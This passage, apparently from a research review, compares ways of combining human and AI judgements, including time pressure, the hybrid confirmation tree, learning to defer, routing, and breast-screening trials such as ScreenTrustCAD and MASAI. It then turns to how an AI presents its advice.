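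Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as reliance. The pathologists gave the AI's number more weight under the countdown, but it didn't move them across the 25% line any more often. A measure of weight detects small shifts that a count of reversed decisions misses. The studies also differ in how much effort it took to get advice. The pathologists had the AI's estimate in front of them, so using it saved time, while the puzzle-solvers had to use some of their 30 seconds to ask for help.

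People also respond differently to the same deadline. Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with several kinds of AI assistance and found that time pressure changed how they used each kind. Overreliers, people who often accepted wrong recommendations, used the assistance differently from everyone else. An average over both groups can hide opposite reactions, and a form of assistance that helps one group under pressure may not help the other.

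According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' performance with an AI's help and found that those with less time stayed closer to the AI's answer. Participants who knew more about the task were better at moving away from it. To make better use of limited time, the researchers proposed giving people more time on cases where the AI is likely to be wrong and less on the rest.

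A radiologist with 20 minutes for ten scans could spend six minutes on each of the two doubtful ones and one minute on each of the other eight, instead of two minutes on every scan. This works only if the AI's confidence, or some other signal, correctly identifies the two scans that most need checking. If it doesn't, the radiologist will have one minute instead of two to notice the AI's mistake on a scan that was wrongly passed over.

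## What is gained by combining separate human and AI judgements?

In the workflows described so far, one person sees the AI's recommendation and decides whether to follow it. This is hard to do well. The veterinary radiologists kept nearly all their own answers, while many of the doctors listening to heart sounds gave up correct ones. Another approach is to collect the person's and the AI's answers separately and combine them with a fixed rule. Nobody then has to evaluate advice, and the judgements are procedurally independent. The gain in accuracy depends on whether the errors are also statistically independent, and in practice they seldom are.

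### Why are several judgements better than one?

The classic argument for combining judgements is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. If each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question correctly more than half the time, and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is more accurate than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if three radiologists are each right 75% of the time, at least two are right in 84% of cases. With five radiologists, the majority is right in 90%. Voting lowers accuracy when each member is right less than half the time, so three people who are each right 40% of the time reach only 35% by voting.

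The gain disappears if everyone makes the same mistakes, like the doctors with the flawed textbook. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that people who decide separately still tend to use similar information and process it in similar ways. An AI may therefore be a more useful voter than another person. In five of the six datasets they studied, people's answers overlapped more with one another's than with the AI's.

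### How does the hybrid confirmation tree work?

The hybrid confirmation tree is a simple way to pool human and AI judgements:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

At least one person therefore endorses every decision. If all errors are unrelated and both people have the same accuracy, the accuracy of the tree is:

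accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)pH + (1 − pH)pAI·pH

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second term, the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first. In the third, the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person sides with the AI.

In the earlier worked example, the person was right 75% of the time and the AI 85%. The tree's accuracy is 0.638 + 0.084 + 0.159, or 88%, higher than either alone. The first person and the AI disagree in 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85, or 32.5%, of cases, and a second person is consulted only in those cases. If each human judgement takes 4 minutes, the average case takes 4 × 1.325 = 5.3 minutes of person-time. A majority vote of three people, with the third consulted only when the first two disagree, would take an average of 9.5 minutes of person-time per case and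 reach 84% accuracy.

The AI's answer stands unless both people oppose it. The tree therefore beats the AI alone only if, in the cases where both people disagree with the AI, they are right more often than it is. If errors are unrelated and each person is right 75% of the time, this holds as long as the AI's accuracy is below 90%.

### What happens when people and the AI make the same mistakes?

In real data, tie-breakers do worse than the formula assumes. *Beyond AI advice*, by the same research team, found that they gave the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong. Leaving the first term unchanged and putting these rates into the other two gives:

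0.638 + 0.1125 × 0.47 + 0.2125 × 0.71 = 0.84

The tree is now slightly less accurate than the AI alone. The two people jointly overrule the AI in about 11% of cases, rightly in 5.3% of all cases and wrongly in 6.2%. The main reason is the 47% figure. Cases that the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too, so even when the first person has the right answer, the second often repeats the AI's mistake.

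Overlapping errors would also change the first term, because the person and the AI would be right on the same cases more often. If they were both right in 70% of cases instead of 64%, and the tie-breaking rates stayed the same, only 20% of cases would need a second person and accuracy would be 83%. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, it stands because no second person reviews the case.

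| Workflow in the worked example | Minutes per case, AI at 85% | Accuracy, AI at 85% | Accuracy, AI at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 85% | 50% |
| Person alone | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Human-first | 5 | 80% | 72% |
| Tree, unrelated errors | 5.3 | 88% | 75% |
| Tree, observed tie-breaking rates | 5.3 | 84% | 64% |
| Three-person majority, unrelated errors | 9.5 | 84% | 84% |

The last column shows the results if the AI fails unnoticed. The 64% may be too pessimistic for a sudden fault, since images that broken software misreads are not necessarily hard for people. With the tree, the share of cases needing a tie-break would rise from 32.5% to 50%, which would warn people of the failure, as the recorded first answers would in a human-first workflow.

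Results from actual decisions are much like the calculation with observed rates. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection, forecasts of world events and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. In all six datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone.

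### Is the tree better than giving people advice?

A hospital that insists on human involvement has to compare the tree with other workflows that involve people. *Beyond AI advice* compared it with showing people the AI's recommendation, using ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies and spotting fake hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a tie-break in 20 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

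| When the first person and the AI disagreed | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advised person ended with the right answer | 34% | 80% |
| Tie-breaker gave the right answer | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. A tie-breaker has no first answer to keep. The tree did better overall because disagreements in which the AI was right were more common (21% of all cases) than those in which it was wrong (13%). It gained about 0.21 × 37 = 7.8 points from the first kind and lost about 0.13 × 33 = 4.3 from the second.

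The tree's advantage over people advised by the AI depends on how often the AI is right. Across all cases, the tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than those people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would be the better choice whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. In the ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time on average.

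The tree also uses more human labour in this comparison, so part of its advantage may come from having a second person on the hard cases, whether or not the judgements are independent. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give advised people a second opinion on the same share of cases.

The gain depends a good deal on who breaks the ties. In the five datasets that recorded the same people with and without advice, the least accurate third did 17 points better in a tree with a highly accurate tie-breaker than with advice. The most accurate third gained 5.6 points. With a tie-breaker from the least accurate third, everyone did slightly worse than with advice. A hospital could therefore have trainees make the first judgement and senior doctors settle disagreements, which would also use less of the senior doctors' time.

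### Why do people use advice badly?

*Beyond AI advice* explains the results with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here, saying yes means accepting advice that contradicts one's own answer. The theory turns H and F, the acceptance rates in the earlier formula for advised people, into two measures:

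discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong has a d′ of 0. A positive c means that a person tends to reject advice, whatever its quality.

The average rates in the data, H = 0.34 and F = 0.20, give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, and they were reluctant to take either.

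In the worked example, a person in the human-first workflow would improve from 80% to 83% if she lost her reluctance to accept advice (c = 0) but remained equally good at telling right advice from wrong. If she accepted nearly all advice, she would only match the AI's 85%. To reach the 88% that the tree achieves with unrelated errors, she would need a d′ of about 1.35 with no bias for or against advice. She would then accept 75% of the right advice that contradicts her and reject 75% of the wrong advice.

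The model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. According to the model, the main obstacle varies by task. For the fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so accepting more advice would have closed the gap. For judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so only getting much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice would have helped.

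### When does the tree do worse?

The tree's accuracy depends on how well people can do the task. *Beyond AI advice* also compared the tree with advice that came with explanations or other information, such as highlighted words or the AI's accuracy. The tree was less accurate in 3 of these 16 comparisons, all on the hotel reviews. Tie-breakers on that task are right only 51% of the time, so the formula predicts about 70% accuracy for the tree, compared with 87% for the AI alone. The tree's largest loss, 6.0 points, was to advice shown with the AI's accuracy. The smallest, 1.2 points, could easily be due to chance.

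In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in four medical studies. They used doctors' and students' recorded answers to simulate the same tree, which they call "displacement".

| Accuracy | Knee MRI | Heart traces (ECG) | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
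| AI-first | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Tree | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

The tree did best in three studies, although its lead over the human-first workflow on X-rays was not significant. On the heart traces, where people were barely better than chance, the tree did worse than the AI alone and much worse than the AI-first workflow. But different people used the two advice workflows in that study, so the AI-first group may have led partly because its members were more skilled.

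The tree beat the AI alone in three of these four studies, but in none of the six datasets of Berger and colleagues. In those three studies, people were about as accurate as the AI, which is when the theory predicts a gain. The MRI result also matches the formula for unrelated errors almost exactly, but Cabitza and colleagues used a simulated AI in that study, and its errors may have had less in common with the radiologists' than a real system's would.

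### Would a better voting rule help?

The tree gives each vote the same weight. If errors are unrelated, the best weight for a vote is the natural logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. A person who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1 and a weight of 1.1. An AI that is right 85% of the time has a weight of 1.7, so it outweighs one person but not two who agree. The tree is therefore the best rule at these accuracies. If the AI is right 95% of the time, its weight is 2.9, which is more than both people's combined, so consulting them cannot improve accuracy.

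More elaborate methods learn the weights from past cases and can account for shared errors. Berger and colleagues note that these methods often need substantial training data, while the tree needs none. But the theorem by Peng and colleagues implies that a rule that needs no data cannot be safe in every setting.

### What happens when an AI replaces a radiologist?

All the results for the tree come from combining answers already given by people who did not know they were breaking a tie. In a working clinic, a tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed and might take longer over it, while first readers might become less careful if they expected the AI to catch their mistakes. Breast screening provides evidence about such effects, because many programmes already have two people read each scan separately. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for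 double reading* puts the resulting increase in cancers detected at 6 to 15%. Disagreements, and in some programmes all scans flagged by a reader, then go to arbitration, which is usually a discussion between two readers.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI each read the scans of 55,581 women without seeing one another's conclusions (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

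| Initial readers | Scans sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

When the AI replaced one radiologist, the workflow found 4% more cancers and recalled slightly fewer women. The trial could not count cancers that all three readers missed, so these figures compare the workflows but don't measure the share of all cancers that each one found.

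For every 100,000 women, the change would save 100,000 readings and increase discussions by 1,562 (21%). A discussion takes much longer than a reading. If it takes five times as long, the number of readings falls by 50% but total person-time falls by only 39%.

The hospital group has since adopted this workflow. In the first results, reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024), reading time fell by 36% and the wait for patients fell from five or six weeks to nothing. The share of scans flagged rose from 7.4% to 8.7%, while recalls fell from 2.8% to 2.5%. The article also reports that cancers detected rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per 1,000 women, but the counts it prints work out at 5.7 and 5.8, so detection may not have changed. The results compare two periods, and other changes at the hospital could have contributed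 to the shorter wait.

In Norway, halving the readings would free less than 5% of breast radiologists' working time, even if it led to no extra discussions. Reading screening scans takes about 9% of their time, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*.

### Does arbitration undo the independence?

The amount of extra arbitration depends heavily on local rules. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied past scans from two British screening centres and had 22 readers carry out the arbitrations that an AI second reader would have caused. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the other, which already reviewed every scan that either reader had flagged. The researchers estimate that total reading time fell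 by 40%, again assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading.

A radiologist paired with AI was about as accurate overall as two human readers, but arbitration removed most of the AI's potential advantage. The researchers knew which women had later been diagnosed with cancer, so they could count how many of those cancers had been flagged earlier. Of the cancers that screening found only at the next round, usually three years later, the radiologist or the AI had flagged 34% before arbitration, compared with 13% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8% and 6% respectively.

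The arbitrators could see the AI's marks, and they overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They often had good reason to doubt it, because it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 of these women whose cancer location the researchers knew. The AI also could not compare a scan with the woman's earlier ones, as the arbitrators could. The arbitrators correctly overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall.

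In Stockholm, too, radiologists treated the AI's flags differently from a colleague's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Cancer was found in 22% of the recalled women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 3.4% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Multiplying these rates shows that a flag from the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis about 1% of the time, about twice the 0.5% rate for a flag from one radiologist, even though radiologists acted on the AI's flags about a third as often.

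This does not prove that the radiologists were biased. When only the AI had flagged a scan, they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong with it, which is a reason to doubt the AI's flag. If one radiologist worked with an AI, only one colleague would have cleared the scan, so the trial may underestimate what the AI could contribute in that workflow.

A randomised experiment gives better evidence that the source of an opinion matters. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each scan, the radiologists saw marks made by either an AI or another radiologist. The researchers randomised which marks they saw and whether they were told the source.

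Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had. The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did. Second readers dismissed 63% of its marks on large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of its marks on harmless masses. But after accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist raised the rate at which they corrected errors from 13.6% to 19.1%.

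Doubting the AI was useful in this experiment because the AI was often wrong. In Stockholm, the same doubt may have led radiologists to dismiss early cancers. In both cases, the person who settled the disagreement had seen the AI's opinion and had to judge how far to trust it, which is the problem separate judgements were supposed to avoid.

Hiding the AI's marks from arbitrators would restore the procedural independence that the confirmation tree assumes. But a correctly placed mark can help an arbitrator see a faint tumour that the first radiologist overlooked and that the arbitrator may well miss without it. None of these screening studies compared arbitrators who saw the AI's marks with those who did not. As a compromise, arbitrators could record their own reading before seeing the marks. That would add person-time to the slowest step in the workflow, and the arbitrators might then cling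 to their first answers, as the veterinary radiologists did.

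## Can human time be reserved for the cases that need it?

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a second person looks only at disputed cases, but a first person still has to judge every case. Routing avoids this by having the AI decide the cases it is likely to get right, while people decide the rest, with or without its advice. This can save a lot of human time and even raise accuracy, but no person checks the cases the AI decides, including those where it is confident and wrong.

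### When should a case go to a person?

For a single case, let a be the chance that the AI gets it right and h the chance that a person does. The person needs t minutes. Let λ be the price of one minute, measured in correct decisions. A hospital that would spend up to 50 minutes of a radiologist's time to get one more correct decision has a λ of 1/50, or 0.02. The AI's decision is then worth a, and the person's is worth h minus the price of her time. The case should go to her when:

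h − λt > a

Suppose the AI has a 62% chance of reading a scan correctly, and the radiologist has a 75% chance but needs 4 minutes. If the hospital subtracts 0.02 for each minute of her time, her reading scores 0.75 − 0.08 = 0.67, which is higher than the AI's 0.62, so she reads the scan. If the hospital values her time twice as highly and subtracts 0.04 per minute, her score falls to 0.59 and the AI reads the scan instead.

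Many hospitals have a fixed number of staff hours but no explicit minimum for how much accuracy a minute of staff time should add. They can rank cases by (h − a)/t, the accuracy gained per minute, and work down the list until the hours run out. The gain per minute on the last case is then their implicit minimum.

The rule depends on how much more accurate the person is likely to be than the AI, not just on how unsure the AI is. If a scan is so blurred that both have a 55% chance of being right, sending it to the radiologist takes four minutes and makes a correct answer no more likely. But a scan should go to her if the AI is 80% sure about a strange shadow that she would recognise at once as a pacemaker. Where some errors do more harm than others, a hospital can apply the same rule using expected harm instead of accuracy.

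### How can a system estimate both chances?

The usual estimate of a is the AI's own confidence, which is safe to use only if the AI is calibrated. An AI that reports 90% confidence on cases it gets right 62% of the time will keep cases that a person would have judged better.

Miscalibration is fairly easy to correct using past cases with known answers. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true" as its next word, relative to "false". They sorted these scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true, so if 70% of the statements in a bin were true, each one got an estimate of 70%.

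This corrects the AI's confidence scores but cannot make it better at telling easy cases from hard ones. If a calibrated AI gives every case the same confidence, the rule will send people either every case or none.

Estimating h requires data on people. The simplest method uses their average accuracy, which ignores the possibility that they struggle with the same cases as the AI. Learning to defer instead estimates how well both the person and the AI will do on each case. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues (2018) proposed deferral as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and AI, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) framed it as training two parts together, one that predicts the answer and one that decides whether to hand the case over. Training penalises the system equally for keeping a case and getting it wrong and for handing over a case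 that the expert gets wrong. The system therefore learns to hand over the cases where the expert tends to do better, and the predicting part can specialise in the rest.

The training data must include both an expert's answer to each case and the correct answer, and few organisations record both. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) also acknowledges that its analysis assumes a fixed mix of cases and does not cover experts whose behaviour changes.

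### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI is 95% accurate on 700 easy cases and 62% accurate on 300 hard ones, and its confidence correctly separates the two groups. People are 75% accurate and take 4 minutes per case.

| Workflow | Correct decisions out of 1,000 | Person-time per case |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 851 | 0 |
| People decide everything | 750 | 4 minutes |
| People decide the 300 hard cases | 890 | 1.2 minutes |
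| The same, if people are only 65% accurate on hard cases | 860 | 1.2 minutes |

Routing is 89% accurate. In the earlier example, where errors were unrelated, the hybrid confirmation tree was 88% accurate but took 5.3 minutes per case. The comparison favours routing because it assumes that the AI can identify exactly which cases are hard, which the tree doesn't need to do.

Compared with leaving everything to the AI, routing uses 1,200 minutes to gain 39 correct decisions, or about 31 minutes for each. If people are only 65% accurate on the hard cases, routing gains 9, or about 133 minutes for each. A hospital willing to spend 50 minutes per extra correct decision should send the hard cases to people in the first situation and leave them with the AI in the second. Average human accuracy could be 75% in both situations, so the hospital can't tell from the average which one it is in.

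People can judge all 300 hard cases with full procedural independence. But the AI also makes 35 errors on the 700 easy cases, and these pass without human judgement.

### What did the fact-checking experiment find?

Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of this rule that gave no weight to time. A designer can choose which statements the AI will settle and what to tell people about the rest, so there are far too many workflows to test one by one. The researchers simplified the problem by assuming that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI conveys, not on how it conveys it. The designer then needs only one curve to describe people, V(x), which gives their accuracy when the AI tells them that a statement has probability x of being true.

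The AI answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when x is below, so its own accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. The AI should settle a statement whenever that accuracy is higher than V(x).

The curve was estimated from the answers of 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate in view. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the AI. Based on this curve, the best policy was for the AI to decide those statements and for people to judge the rest with its estimate in view.

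The researchers then tested this policy and four others on new participants. All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. The predicted winner was the most accurate, at 74.9%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. At 20 seconds of human time per statement, each additional correct verdict took about 21 minutes.

When people had to judge every statement, a simpler display also worked. The AI's estimates were grouped as low, middling or high, and people saw only the average probability for the group. They were 72.5% accurate, compared with 72.3% when they saw the exact estimate.

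A perfectly rational person who sees a calibrated estimate will do at least as well, on average, as they would by copying it. Giving such people fewer cases would save time but not improve accuracy. The participants did worse because they were too sure of their own views. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when people judged everything, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1 points.

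The drop in effort when the AI was confident, described in an earlier section, did little damage by comparison. But the participants were amateurs. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the opposite bias in professional radiologists, who judged their own information roughly correctly but gave the AI too little weight. The range of cases worth automating may therefore differ a good deal between professions.

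### How good does a warning flag have to be?

In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's own estimate showed where people were needed. Heydari calculates the value of a separate warning flag, raised before anyone starts work. The model has 25 equally common types of case. The AI solves 20 of them and fails on the other 5, its blind spots. A person can solve 17 of the 25. The model subtracts 0.06 of a correct answer for the effort of working on a case independently, and it assumes that if either the person or the AI has the right answer, that answer always becomes the final one.

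The flag's value depends on which 17 types the person knows. The table compares people who know only one of the AI's blind spots with people who know an average of 2.7. In the model, how much people relied on AI while learning accounts for this difference.

| Correct answers per case, minus effort | Knows 1 blind spot | Knows 2.7 blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 0.800 | 0.800 |
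| Person works on every case | 0.780 | 0.849 |
| Flag catches 60% of AI failures, with 40% false alarms | 0.798 | 0.839 |
| Flag catches 80%, with 20% false alarms | 0.813 | 0.868 |
| Perfect flag | 0.828 | 0.897 |

With a perfect flag, the person works on only a fifth of the cases, so average effort falls from 0.06 to 0.012 with no loss of correct answers. With the 80% flag, she works on 32% of cases, and half of those are false alarms, but using the flag is still better than checking every case or none.

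The 60% flag is worse than no flag. The person who knows more of the blind spots does better by checking every case, and the other person does better by checking none. If the false-alarm rate falls as the detection rate rises, as in the table, a flag has to catch roughly two thirds of the AI's failures before it is worth using. Heydari warns that real confidence estimates take resources to produce and are imperfect. The model's assumption that people always keep their correct answers is also optimistic, since the doctors in the heart-sound experiment often abandoned theirs.

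### Does routing work in breast screening?

MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, tested routing by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI system also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more.

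*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported how cancers were distributed across the scores among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI risk score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
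| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The software concentrated 85% of the detected cancers in 7% of the scans. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. At that speed, finding one cancer would take about 100 hours among the lowest-risk scans and about 4 hours among those scoring 8 or 9. Leaving the lowest-risk scans to the AI would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings.

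In the trial, a radiologist still read every scan, partly because the legal position of an AI that decides alone is uncertain. Radiologists can also use information the software lacks. About a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the follow-up results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These results include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

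| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The number of cases that went to a discussion between two radiologists hardly changed. Nobody measured the time saved, and only the suspicious scans, which may take longer to read, still had two readers.

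Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This was enough to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which was the trial's main purpose.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). So most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have grown until the next screening round, so finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting them raises the measured sensitivity without benefiting anyone. The results from Hernström and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and AI screening did not find more of the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

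MASAI compared whole workflows, so it provides little evidence about independent judgement. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start and turned on the AI's marks at the end of each reading. In both groups, the second radiologist could see what the first had concluded. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to create a "beneficial bias" that would reduce false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the scores, the marks or the routing.

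The radiologists still used their own judgement. They were told to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. The AI group's lead in cancer detection grew from 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' growing familiarity with the software and trust in it could be one reason. Lång and colleagues warn that this trust could later turn into overreliance.

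All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, but results elsewhere look similar. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans with AI, while reading work fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it.

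### What happens to confident errors?

In the 1,000-case example, full routing leaves the AI's 35 confident errors uncorrected because people never review the 700 easy cases. But if people judged those cases alone, at 75% accuracy, they would make 175 errors. Showing them the AI's answers would help only if they could tell which 35 were wrong.

The objection is more serious if the errors are concentrated in a particular group. Suppose 50 of the 700 easy cases are women with breast implants, and the AI is right on only 60% of them but on 98% of the other 650. Its accuracy over the 700 is still 95%, so it looks well calibrated. The hospital should have sent those 50 women to a radiologist, but it couldn't have known this from the overall figures. It has to check calibration separately for each group it cares about, which takes more data.

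The hospital could look for such problems with a random audit, in which someone judges 5% of the easy cases (35 of 700) without seeing the AI's answer. This would add only 0.14 minutes per case. On average, the audit would include fewer than two of the 35 errors among the easy cases, so its purpose is to estimate how common errors are. An auditor who is right 75% of the time is not accurate enough, because most of her disagreements with the AI would be her own mistakes. The audit needs a better standard, such as a panel of experts or the patient's later diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a sample of cases with known answers also lets a designer recalibrate the AI.

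### Do people judge well when they see only hard cases?

People are often less accurate on the cases an AI passes to them than on cases overall. Without seeing the AI's estimate, the fact-checkers were right on 69% of all statements but on about 64% of those where the AI was unsure. A hospital that uses doctors' average accuracy to decide which cases to send them will therefore send too many. It should measure their accuracy on the cases it plans to send.

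A queue of hard cases can also change what people expect to find. In a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, half the women had cancer, and radiologists flagged far more scans than the original screeners had. Mixing audited easy cases into the queue would make it more like ordinary work and preserve a little of the practice people lose by doing fewer cases. Heydari also suggests inserting deliberate errors to test whether reviewers still notice them.

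Some of the time that routing saves could be used on the hard cases. If up to three people judged each of the 300 hard cases and the majority decided, overall accuracy in the example would rise from 89% to 92%, at just under 3 minutes per case. This assumes that the people's errors are unrelated. If each person were only 65% accurate on hard cases, overall accuracy with majority voting would be 88%.

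### What if the mix of cases changes?

Routing still works reasonably well when the AI detects a change. If the hard cases increase from 300 to 600, it sends twice as many cases to people. Accuracy falls to 83% and person-time doubles to 2.4 minutes per case. If a clinic cannot double its staff hours, patients wait longer and longer, even though the routing rule is working as intended.

A change that lowers the AI's accuracy is much more dangerous if its confidence doesn't fall too. Suppose a new scanner reduces the AI's accuracy to 50% on all cases but leaves its confidence the same. The AI still keeps the same 700 cases but gets half of them wrong, so overall accuracy falls to 58%. In the earlier example of such a failure, the human-first workflow still reached 72% because people had judged every case.

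The hard cases that people review would give them little warning. If people's errors are unrelated to the AI's, they already disagree with the AI on 44% of these cases, and that would rise only to 50%, while disagreement on audited easy cases would rise from 28% to 50%. If the hospital had reliable answers for the 35 audited cases, it would find about 17 AI errors where it expected two.

Audits are slower to detect small declines. The hospital would need about 185 audited cases to have a good chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, and at this rate it would have to see more than 5,000 patients to collect them. Software updates can cause changes of this size as easily as new scanners can. Lång and colleagues say that hospitals using such systems need to monitor the algorithm's performance continuously.

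## How should an AI present its advice to someone who must decide?

Once a case reaches a person, the designer still has to choose what the AI shows that person. For a suspicious mammogram, the software could show the radiologist only an answer ("recall this patient"), or add its reasons or a probability. It could instead list the signs for and against cancer without giving an answer, display a question about a particular shadow, or show nothing until she clicks a button. Most of these can come before or after she reads the scan, so the form of the advice is a separate choice from its timing.

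A bare answer is the quickest to read, but it gives the decision-maker nothing to check it against. Other ways of presenting advice are meant to help people tell good advice from bad. In experiments, extra evidence has usually slowed decisions, and it has improved them only under some conditions.

### Why did explanations disappoint?

Le and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, so accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. Researchers had long hoped that explanations would help people accept recommendations with sound reasons and reject the rest. One of the studies, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), used AI systems that were right 75 to 87% of the time. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports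 that the AI's recommendations improved people's performance in that study, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

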